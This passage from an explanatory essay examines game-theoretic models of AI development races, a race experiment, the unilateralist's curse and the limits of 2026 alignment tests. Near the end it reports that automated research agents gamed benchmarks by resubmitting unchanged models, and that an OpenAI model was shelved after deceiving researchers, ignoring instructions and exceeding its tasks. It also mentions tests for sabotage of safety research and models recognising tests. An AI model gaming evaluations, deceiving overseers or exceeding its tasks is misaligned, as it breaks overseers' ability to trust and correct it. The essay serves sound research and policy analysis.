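A cut in the hazard does the most damage if it stops just below the lower cutoff, where racing brings a 39 percent chance of disaster in one time unit. At a hazard of 0.1 the chance falls to about 10 percent, but that is still worse than pacing at a hazard of 1.2. If the firms had already been racing, though, every one of these cuts would have made them safer. For instance, at a hazard of 0.8, racing is one of two equilibria and brings a 55 percent chance of disaster, so firms already racing would benefit from a cut to 0.4.

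### Different kinds of alignment progress

A one-time cut in the hazard and faster safety progress therefore have opposite effects on racing, although people might describe both as progress on alignment. The cut encourages racing by making it less dangerous to go beyond the threshold. Faster safety progress discourages it, because pacing firms can stay at the threshold while advancing at 85 percent of racing speed instead of 50 percent.

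A better emergency shutdown for AI systems that nobody fully understands might work mainly in the first way. A tool that let researchers check each new generation of AI almost as fast as developers build it would work in the second way. Many real methods would probably work in both ways, and their effect on racing would depend on the mix.

A safety advance could also raise the threshold once without changing how fast it rises afterward. For example, a new training method might make systems reliable up to a higher level of capability. A one-time rise leaves both cutoffs unchanged. If the threshold jumped by one unit in the starting case, both firms could race without risk for two time units, until they reached the threshold again, and then go back to pacing.

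Such a jump in the threshold could even restore pacing, by bringing firms back within the range where they would wait for safety to catch up. Firms far beyond the threshold may not wait, because they would lose growth while they paused and remain exposed to disaster the whole time. In the starting case, two level firms would race if they were more than about 0.05 units above the threshold, even at a hazard of 1.2. At the speeds in the example, racing firms would cover that distance in about a tenth of a time unit. In the model, restraint has to begin before the technology has gone too far, though the high discount rate makes the range especially narrow here.

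### When the danger rises gradually

The worked example exaggerates what faster safety progress can do, because the full hazard applies as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. Real danger might grow gradually as capability gets further ahead of safety.

Fudenberg and Koh also analyzed a hazard that starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Faster safety progress still favors pacing, and a lower hazard favors racing. But unless the hazard rises steeply enough, the racing equilibrium remains even when safety progress is arbitrarily close to racing speed. With the other numbers from the example, only racing is possible if the hazard rises by less than 4 for each unit of excess capability, however close *g* comes to 1. If it rises by between 4 and 8, racing is still one of the possible outcomes.

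When *g* is close to 1, racing firms move away from the threshold very slowly. They gain little by racing but also add little danger, so comparing the two no longer favors pacing. Patience also matters when the danger grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later part and are more willing to pace. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs don't depend on the discount rate.

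In a different model, more productive safety research makes developers race faster. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. Safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger at every later stage. In the baseline, the labs devote half their computing power to capability research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

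Suppose safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept their old speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. Instead they raise the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Each month of delay now removes more of the danger ahead, but there is less danger left to remove, so the labs see less reason to wait. Across the larger improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

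The results differ because safety research works differently in each model. In Gan's, it lowers the hazard at every later level of capability, so it has some of the same effects as a cut in the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it raises the level of capability that firms can reach without any danger. The claim that faster safety progress encourages restraint is therefore more likely to hold for research that establishes how far developers can safely go than for research that makes every system somewhat less dangerous.

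Gan's labs also get safer overall, which is the more common result when developers adjust their speed by degrees. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model of competing companies by Robert Trager and colleagues. When safety gets cheaper, companies may use some of the improvement to build more powerful and riskier systems. Competition can cancel out a small improvement, but a large enough one still lowers the risk.

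In that model, a safety improvement can even raise the total risk, but only if it helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Safety improvements always help when companies already push performance as far as they practically can, because those companies have no room to take more risk. Similarly, in the RAND game, a cut in the shared cost helps countries that are already racing.

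A net increase in danger is therefore most plausible when restraint is all or nothing, as in an agreement that both sides either keep or abandon, and less plausible when developers are already moving fast and would speed up only a little.

### Firms that disagree about the danger

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard exactly and agree on it, but actual estimates vary widely. Gan cites a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for development at full speed with almost no safety effort, a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100 from one group of forecasters, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Part of this spread arises because the figures are for different questions. But if two firms applied the first two figures to the same period, their hazards would differ by a factor of almost five, and in the worked example a factor of three separates pacing from racing.

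If two firms disagree about the hazard, the more optimistic one may decide the outcome for both. Suppose one believes the hazard is 0.4 and the other believes it is 1.2. The first firm expects to do better by racing than by pacing forever, so it leaves the threshold. Its capability then determines the hazard, so the second firm can no longer prevent the danger by slowing down and would only lose profit. The second firm therefore races too, even though it thinks the race is a bad idea.

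In the same way, a mistaken belief that the hazard had fallen to 0.4 could start a race when it was actually still 1.2. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also see each other's progress, and they find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their newest systems.

### Firms with different strengths and motives

The two firms are also equally capable and have the same profit formula. Abraham and colleagues list the omission of unequal payoffs among the limitations of their own game, noting that one country might gain more from being first or be better able to shift the risks onto others.

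Suppose that in the earlier RAND example the shared cost is 30, but one country values being first at 180 points instead of 100. It now gains 40 points by accelerating alone, which is more than the shared cost, so it accelerates. The other country still prefers mutual restraint but can't have it, so it accelerates too. Restraint lasts only if the shared cost exceeds the larger of the two countries' gains from accelerating alone. A fall in the shared cost could therefore end restraint between two different countries even if it would be harmless between two similar ones.

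Helping the more careful side does not always solve the problem. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied government subsidies that lower the price of computing power for developers who choose their own level of safety. Subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer often makes AI safer, since a large enough subsidy can discourage its rivals from risky competition. Subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm.

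### Who pays for safety research

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. But real AI companies employ many of the researchers who work on alignment and decide how much computing power those researchers get.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the industry splits into more firms, a larger share of its resources goes to speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Giving each firm more resources always shortens the expected time to AGI, but they find that its effect on the risk reverses at a critical market size. Above that size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

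If racing takes people and computers away from safety work, *g* falls and both cutoffs rise. In the starting case of the worked example, the hazard of 1.2 is above both cutoffs, so universal racing is not an equilibrium. If competition lowered *g* from 0.5 to 0.3, the cutoffs would rise to 0.7 and 1.4, and universal racing would become an equilibrium alongside pacing.

Racing could instead raise *g* if more capable systems speed up alignment research. Firms that pace also have a reason to pay for safety research. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.85 makes pacing about 8 percent more valuable to each firm in the example, because both can grow faster without danger. But if the results are public, a firm gets the same benefit when its rival pays, so each may wait for the other to pay.

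### Counting only lost profit

The least realistic assumption may be that firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. The people who run AI companies would presumably also care about the harm to themselves, their families and everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that if firms took any of this harm into account, pacing would be easier to sustain and the conditions under which they always race would be narrower.

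Even modest concern about a disaster can change the result of the worked example. Suppose each firm counts a disaster as an extra loss equal to its own value under pacing, on top of the lost profits. When the firms compare racing together with pacing together, this has the same effect as doubling the hazard from 0.4 to 0.8. That is above the lower cutoff of 0.5, so both firms would again prefer pacing.

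Some firms may have less reason to slow down than Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes. Gan points out that when each lab develops its own system, it adds only part of the industry's total danger. A lab deciding whether to speed up considers its own loss from the danger it adds and ignores the losses it imposes on other labs. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also ignore each other's losses, but a leader that slows down to the threshold removes all the danger for as long as it stays ahead, so it has a stronger reason to slow down.

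Governments should care about far more than company profits. If the extra loss from a disaster were nine times a firm's value, the hazard would count ten times as much, and racing together would beat pacing only at hazards below 0.05. Such a government would keep its developers at the threshold after most partial improvements in alignment, including the cut from 1.2 to 0.4. It would still let them race at a hazard of 0.04, which means roughly a 4 percent chance of disaster per unit of time.

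## Models and experiments in which the size of the risk does not decide the race

In the models described so far, developers hold back when the risk of disaster is large enough, so a partial alignment method can do harm by removing that restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster does not affect whether a developer holds back, because a developer that waited would suffer just as badly from it. If that is right, the race would happen even without partial alignment, and partial alignment would make the result less bad.

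### Why the cost of disaster cancels out

Tan, a finance researcher, treats AGI as an investment that either of two players can make at any time. Investors usually have reason to delay a risky, irreversible project, since they may learn more by waiting. But they also have reason to hurry if a rival might invest first. In Tan's model, the first player to deploy AGI is the leader, the other is the follower, and the game then ends.

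Let *V* be the value of an aligned AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is aligned, and *D* the cost of a disaster to each player. If the leader takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

leader = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = −(1 − π)*D*

A player is indifferent between leading and following when the expected payoffs from the two are equal. The disaster term is the same on both sides, so it cancels, leaving π*V* = *I*. Each player therefore wants to deploy first whenever AGI is worth more than *I*/π, however large *D* is. If the follower gets a share *S* of the prize, the threshold rises to *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), but it still doesn't depend on *D*.

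Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that waits can expect to survive. Its payoff from waiting is then roughly zero, so nothing offsets the expected harm from disaster. If π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, striking is worthwhile only when the value of victory exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. That threshold rises with *D*, as deterrence requires. The critics' worry about leaky shields also fits this formula, because a shield that weakens retaliation lowers *D* and therefore the threshold.

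### Deploying at an expected loss

A player may want to deploy first even when it expects a net loss from doing so. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". It begins at *I*/π, where leading becomes better than following, and ends at (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where the leader breaks even.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI becomes technically possible when an aligned system would be worth 100 points and deploying it costs 10.

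| Risk of disaster | Cost of disaster to each player | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading | Suicide region (value of AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | −30 | −80 | 50 | 17 to 150 |
| 40% | 600 | −190 | −240 | 50 | 17 to 417 |
| 15% | 200 | 45 | −30 | 75 | 12 to 47 |
| 15% | 600 | −15 | −90 | 75 | 12 to 118 |

At a 40 percent risk, making a disaster three times as bad leaves both players far worse off, but leading is still 50 points better than following. The suicide region widens because its upper end moves from 150 to 417. The players deploy at exactly the same values as before, but more of those deployments are now bad bets.

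Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found similar races, which firms enter despite expecting a loss, but only when the market is larger than a critical size. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

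### What partial alignment would do in this race

In the example, an alignment method that cuts the risk from 40 to 15 percent helps both players. If a disaster means a loss of 600 points, the leader's expected loss falls from 190 points to 15 and the follower's from 240 to 90. The race would have happened without the method, so the method did not cause it.

There is a small exception, because the method also lowers the value AGI must have before players want to deploy it, from about 17 points to 12. It makes an aligned system more likely, which gives the leader a better chance of collecting the prize. If AGI were worth 14 points, the players would deploy it only because of the method, and both would expect to lose.

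The exception becomes more important if AGI is already possible and players are waiting only because it is unlikely to be aligned. In Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with time spent on safety research, according to π = 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*), where λ is the speed of learning. Suppose AGI is worth a constant 20 points and deploying it subtracts 10. Players then deploy once the chance of alignment reaches 50 percent. If λ is 0.5 per year, that takes about 17 months. Doubling the speed of safety research cuts the wait to about 8 months but leaves the risk at deployment at 50 percent.

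Tan's result also changes if players think one of them is safer. A player who expects its own system to be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". It equals *D*, the size of the disaster, multiplied by the difference between the two chances of alignment. If one developer has the method and its rival does not, leading is worth another 50 points to it when *D* is 200 and another 150 when *D* is 600. A larger disaster therefore gives that developer more reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It would be sound for a developer that is in fact safer and whose rival is about to deploy, but at most one of the three can be the safest.

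### How sure a player must be that its rival will go ahead

The cancellation depends on Tan's strong assumption that if a player waits, the rival will deploy when the player would have, at the same risk. Waiting then does nothing to protect the player. But if the rival might also wait, waiting has some chance of preventing the disaster.

Suppose a player thinks that if it holds back, its rival will deploy with probability *p*, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get zero. Deploying is then the better choice only if

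π*V* − *I* > (1 − *p*)(1 − π)*D*

The size of the loss from a disaster stops affecting the decision only when *p* is exactly 1. Otherwise, the worse the disaster, the surer a player must be that its rival would cause it anyway. In the example with a 40 percent risk, a player should deploy if it puts *p* above 38 percent when a disaster would take away 200 points, and above 79 percent when it would take away 600.

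When the model includes this doubt, partial alignment can restart a race. Suppose each player loses 600 points in a disaster and sees a 50 percent chance, *p*, that the other would deploy. At a 40 percent risk of disaster, a player deploys only if *p* is above 79 percent, so both wait. When the alignment method cuts the risk to 15 percent, the threshold falls to 17 percent, so both try to deploy first. The leader then expects to lose 15 points and the follower 90, whereas both would score zero if neither deployed.

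Tan's model and the RAND game from the previous section may therefore describe different periods. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues model the period before a race begins, when players can still choose to cooperate. In Tan's own model, the rival accelerates by default. A partial alignment method is more likely to do harm before a race begins, because players are still showing some restraint that it could weaken.

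Whether that period is over depends partly on China. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet racing, a *p* close to 1 is too pessimistic for the United States. They also recommend that the United States work on safety unilaterally as well as through cooperation, which makes little sense if one country's restraint achieves nothing.

The same doubt weakens Tan's prediction about warning shots, which are limited AI disasters that might frighten governments into caution. Tan expects them to have little effect unless they lead governments to change the payoffs, for example through liability rules. If *p* is below 1, a warning shot could slow a race simply by convincing players that *D* is larger than they thought.

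### When a pause makes the leader safer

A disaster also ends both firms' profits in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but the danger there depends only on the more capable firm's position. Tan's premise therefore holds only for the less capable firm.

Fudenberg and Koh also use the shared disaster to show why pausing can be reasonable. If one firm pauses and its rival takes the lead, the rival's position determines the danger. The rival has its own profits to protect, so its interest in avoiding disaster also protects the firm that paused. Tan makes nearly the opposite argument, though he too starts from a disaster that harms everyone.

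In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that each choose whether to race or to pause and make their system fully safe. A country that pauses is less likely to win but still can. The winner's choice determines the risk of catastrophe for both countries, which is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

Their formulas give two thresholds for how bad losing control would have to be for a country to pause. For two equally capable countries in a winner-take-all contest, with the lower setting for technological uncertainty, a country should pause alongside a rival that pauses if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. It should pause even against a rival that races if losing control would be at least 8.9 times as bad.

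Pausing against a racing rival cuts a country's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. It also lowers the total risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent, because the careful country might still win. The second threshold is so high because pausing greatly reduces the chance of winning but only slightly reduces the risk. Tan's conclusion is roughly right for countries below that threshold that are sure their rival will race.

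A country with a large lead can reduce the risk much more by pausing alone. If it would win 90 percent of the time when both sides made the same choice, pausing while its rival raced would still leave it a 67 percent chance of winning and would cut the total risk from 15 to 5 percent. Roussel and colleagues call it "subversion" when the leader pauses and the laggard races, since the laggard is using the leader's caution to catch up.

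Partial alignment can also end restraint in this model. If a method cut the risk from racing to 5 percent without slowing the racer, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 6.8. Two countries that considered losing control five times as bad as winning was good could sustain a mutual pause without the method but not with it.

### The most reckless developer

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) combines parts of both arguments. In its model, players decide how tightly to restrict a technology, and looser restrictions give them a better chance of winning. The player with the loosest restrictions determines the risk of catastrophe for everyone. A more careful player can therefore relax its restrictions to match the most reckless one without adding danger, so in equilibrium all players are equally reckless.

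The risk matters again when a player considers being more reckless than its rivals, because that adds danger. The level of recklessness the players settle on depends on the player that most wants to win. If a small technical advantage is decisive enough, all of them abandon every restriction, even if they care much less about winning than about avoiding a catastrophe.

Polborn's historical example is the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, wrote that he first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. He later said he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, recalled that similar worries contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb.

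Both accounts come from memoirs or recollections, and Polborn calls the precision of Compton's estimate "pure fantasy". Still, Compton's rule depended on the size of the risk and did not account for a German bomb that might carry the same risk. American restraint would also have achieved something, since Germany never came close to building a bomb.

Tan's premise best fits two AI companies that are almost level and ready to deploy, or a small company whose larger rivals will go ahead regardless, but it fits a clear leader poorly. Given its lead over China, the United States as a whole looks more like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though an American company competing closely with another may look more like a player in Tan's. If each new system adds an independent risk, as in the earlier example of two systems with a 40 percent risk each, even a follower's restraint reduces the total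 risk.

Public support for slowing down does not show which model is right, because company leaders could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race if others don't. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a related open letter. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that firms may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company that slowed down alone because of a shared danger would be better evidence against Tan.

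### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to risk in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

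A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants analyzed | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
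| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found a difference of only about 0.03 standard deviations. A separate test of participants' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices either.

People in the 10 percent group chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. When the researchers controlled for nationality and other factors, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

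The rules may explain part of the weak response to risk. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds won the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that one choice carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback. Players at every risk level therefore had a reason to be slightly less safe than their rivals.

### Following the rival and falling behind

The rival's last move predicted choices better than the level of risk did. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. The evidence is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being generally less safe than others. In that analysis, the estimated effect of a rival's Unsafe move on a player who had just chosen Safe was less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and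 narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is even weaker. In one analysis, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter if both players had just chosen Safe (*p* = 0.048). The effect was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices, and it was reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers describe the findings about rivals and race position as exploratory and caution against interpreting them as causal.

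### What the game can show about a shared disaster

The experiment does not test Tan's cancellation, which requires a disaster that hits the loser as hard as the winner. In the experiment, setbacks were private and fell only on winners, so a player could always lower its own risk by choosing Safe, and losing the race removed the risk entirely. According to theory, players had good reason to respond to the level of risk, but they responded only weakly. Their weak response may be better evidence of how people handle probabilities in a short game than of how races with a shared disaster work.

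Taken at face value, the results show that cutting the maximum risk from 60 to 10 percent raised Unsafe choices by only about 8 percentage points. A winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate would have faced a 6 percent chance of a setback instead of 33 percent. The players' extra risk-taking offset only a little of the added safety, which is closer to Gan's partial offset than to players abandoning restraint. But these players had no agreement to hold back, so the game could not show whether a safety improvement would end such an agreement.

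States and companies also differ from people playing alone for £2 in that they have advisers, can negotiate and inspect each other, and seldom know the risk as exactly as these players did. The players' tendency to respond to a rival's behavior probably carries over best. If developers match a rival's caution as well as its recklessness, one developer's restraint can lower *p*.

A better test of Tan's argument would make both players lose money in a disaster, whichever of them caused it. Researchers could vary the size of the loss, and pair some people with a computer that always went ahead and others with a rival who might stop. Tan's result implies that the size of the loss should not affect how people play against the computer, while the formula with *p* implies that it should affect how they play against the rival.

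## What happens when confidence in alignment is overstated

An alignment method that works makes a race less dangerous, even if it also makes the race more likely. If the method doesn't work but people believe it does, their confidence can start the same race without making it any less dangerous.

In the earlier example of two firms at a safety threshold, a real cut in the hazard from 1.2 to 0.4 led the firms to race, with a 33 percent chance of disaster in one time unit. If both firms believe the hazard was cut when it wasn't, they race at the old hazard of 1.2, and the chance is 70 percent.

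The firms also misjudge their own interests. They expect racing to be worth about 2 percent more to them than pacing, but at the true hazard it is worth about 13 percent less. If they made the opposite mistake and paced at a hazard of 0.4 because they thought it was 1.2, each would lose only about 2 percent. Too much confidence therefore loses them far more value than too much caution, even without counting the harm to other people.

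Many mistakes would be less extreme. Suppose the method cuts the hazard from 1.2 to 0.8, but the firms think it has fallen to 0.4. They race and face a 55 percent chance of disaster in one time unit. Firms that knew the true figure could still have paced, so the real progress did no harm by itself.

A period without disaster can make the mistake worse. If the firms initially think hazards of 0.4 and 1.2 are equally likely, one time unit without disaster should raise their confidence in the lower figure from 50 to 69 percent. But even at a hazard of 1.2, they have a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster in that time. Rendall and colleagues saw the same kind of complacency in how states treat nuclear deterrence. Smaller failures could correct the firms' belief sooner, if somebody notices them.

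Overstated confidence can also do damage when firms are not racing. If two pacing firms slightly overestimate the safety threshold, they will develop just beyond the real one and face the full hazard of 1.2, although both think they are being careful. This happens because the example applies the whole hazard as soon as firms cross the real threshold. If the hazard grew gradually from that point, a slight overestimate would add only a little danger.

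A developer with a comfortable lead may stop its safety work too early. In the example of a method that takes six months to cut the risk from 40 to 15 percent, suppose the risk falls evenly and the developer decides after two months that the job is done. It goes ahead believing the risk is 15 percent when it is about 32 percent. It had time for the other four months of work and skipped them only because it was overconfident.

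### Why the most optimistic developer decides

Overconfidence can prevail even when everyone is careful and honest. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider people who can each take an action that affects everyone, and who all want only the common good. If each acts on their own judgment, someone will take the action more often than is best for the group, because one person's mistaken optimism is enough to make it happen and the others cannot prevent it by holding back.

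In an invented example, the true risk of deploying a new AI system is 30 percent. Five developers estimate it independently. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each developer deploys the system if its own estimate is below 20 percent.

A single developer would go ahead about 16 percent of the time, because that is how often its estimate falls at least one standard deviation below the truth. All five hold back only if none of them makes such an error. The chance of that is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so at least one goes ahead 58 percent of the time. With two developers the figure would be 29 percent, and with ten, 82 percent.

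The developers that go ahead also have the worst estimates. On average they put the risk at about 15 percent, half its true level, although nobody in the example is biased toward optimism. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

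A developer that understood this could correct for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the curse doesn't apply to every kind of agent, since a rational one would allow for its own fallibility. In the example, each of the five developers could wait until its own estimate fell below about 12 percent. The chance that at least one would go ahead would then fall back to 16 percent. But if only one developer did this, the chance would still be 52 percent, so the correction depends on the others making it too.

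Commercial rivals have further reasons to be optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted the common good, but a company that expects to profit from a system may accept more risk or look less hard for problems. Its rivals may then follow even if their own estimates have not changed, as the more pessimistic firm did in the two-firm model.

### Shared evidence and shared blind spots

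If the five developers pooled their estimates and acted on the average, their errors would mostly cancel out, and the average would fall below 20 percent only about 1 percent of the time. This works only if the errors are independent, and developers that use the same tests may make the same mistakes. The table shows other cases.

| How the errors are related | One particular developer goes ahead | At least one of five goes ahead | All five go ahead if they act on the average |
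|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 58% | 1% |
| Half of the variance is shared | 16% | 41% | 10% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Independent, but a shared blind spot hides 10 points of risk | 50% | 97% | 50% |

Shared errors make it less likely that one developer will be much more optimistic than the rest, but they also make agreement less reassuring. When the errors are identical, five favorable estimates provide no more evidence than one, and if one developer goes ahead by mistake, they all do.

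A blind spot shared by every test is much worse. If the tests all miss the same 10 percentage points of risk, the developers' estimates center on 20 percent instead of 30. At least one developer then goes ahead almost every time, and even if they pool their estimates, they still have an even chance of making a mistake. They need a different kind of test, because more results from the old ones would make them more confident in an estimate that is too low.

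The curse can also affect a single developer. If it makes small changes to a system and retests it five times, with an independent error each time, it has the same 58 percent chance of getting at least one estimate below 20 percent. If the developer can deploy after the first good result, its chance of deploying therefore depends on how many times it retests the system as well as on how safe the system is.

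### What alignment tests could establish in 2026

AI agents can now make progress on alignment problems that we know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, ten problems to reduce in small open models. These included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores to choose its next attempt.

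The best methods reduced all ten problems. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. After an average of about six hours, the agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who covered seven of the problems. That comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the winner is.

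Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to what AI companies might eventually rely on, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on a set of simulated conversations to 65 percent, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72 percent. The researchers warn that this result covers only the ten problems they measured and does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

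The study also shows how a developer could wrongly believe it had made progress. When the agents optimized for one benchmark instead of several, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those they resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Monitors caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

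The agents often settled on the same approach. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent used one family of techniques. The agents were copies of one model and could read each other's results, so separate companies' methods would probably differ more. Still, companies that automate their safety research with similar models could share blind spots.

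Failures that nobody has thought to measure are a harder problem. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Their methods could not address these failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training for other tasks.

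*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated safety research could mislead the people who rely on it. Many alignment tasks have no clear test of success and are hard for people to supervise. AI systems doing this research could therefore produce convincing work with critical errors that neither humans nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident that they had succeeded, whereas they would know if the research had simply failed to find a solution.

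Another experiment suggests how hard these judgments are. In Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), safety researchers compared proposals for new safety research. At first they agreed only an estimated 53 percent of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments they felt strongly about after discussing their disagreements. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores and estimated human agreement on those pairs at 77 percent.

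The highest-scoring AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60 percent of these pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so it is hard to say which model is better. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and choosing a research proposal is different from judging whether a particular system is safe. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model will judge alignment research better.

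Even a test that finds no problems can be hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, the British government's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants at an AI company, and found no confirmed case. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which newer systems have since overtaken, and their passing is weak evidence of how their successors would behave.

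In a September 9 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, OpenAI acknowledged that in its own tests "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and evidence that the model could recognize tests.

### When confidence falls

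In the second half of 2026, several developers became less confident and slowed some of their work, even though they had better alignment methods than before and far more capable systems to sell. Partial success therefore does not always make developers overconfident.

In August OpenAI paused part of its work after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A few days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic, the more confident company, carried on, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. The two-firm model would predict that OpenAI, the less confident company, would feel compelled to follow, but it did not.

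According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It used the time to better isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on August 28.

Tan claims that a shared disaster gives nobody a reason to wait. OpenAI's pause comes close to the evidence that was missing against this claim, since its main rival did not slow down. But the pause was short, and OpenAI had private reasons for it. A company whose model breaks into other organizations' systems can expect lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, even if its rivals suffer nothing. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

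OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed on September 28 that it would not release the new model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, said that in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

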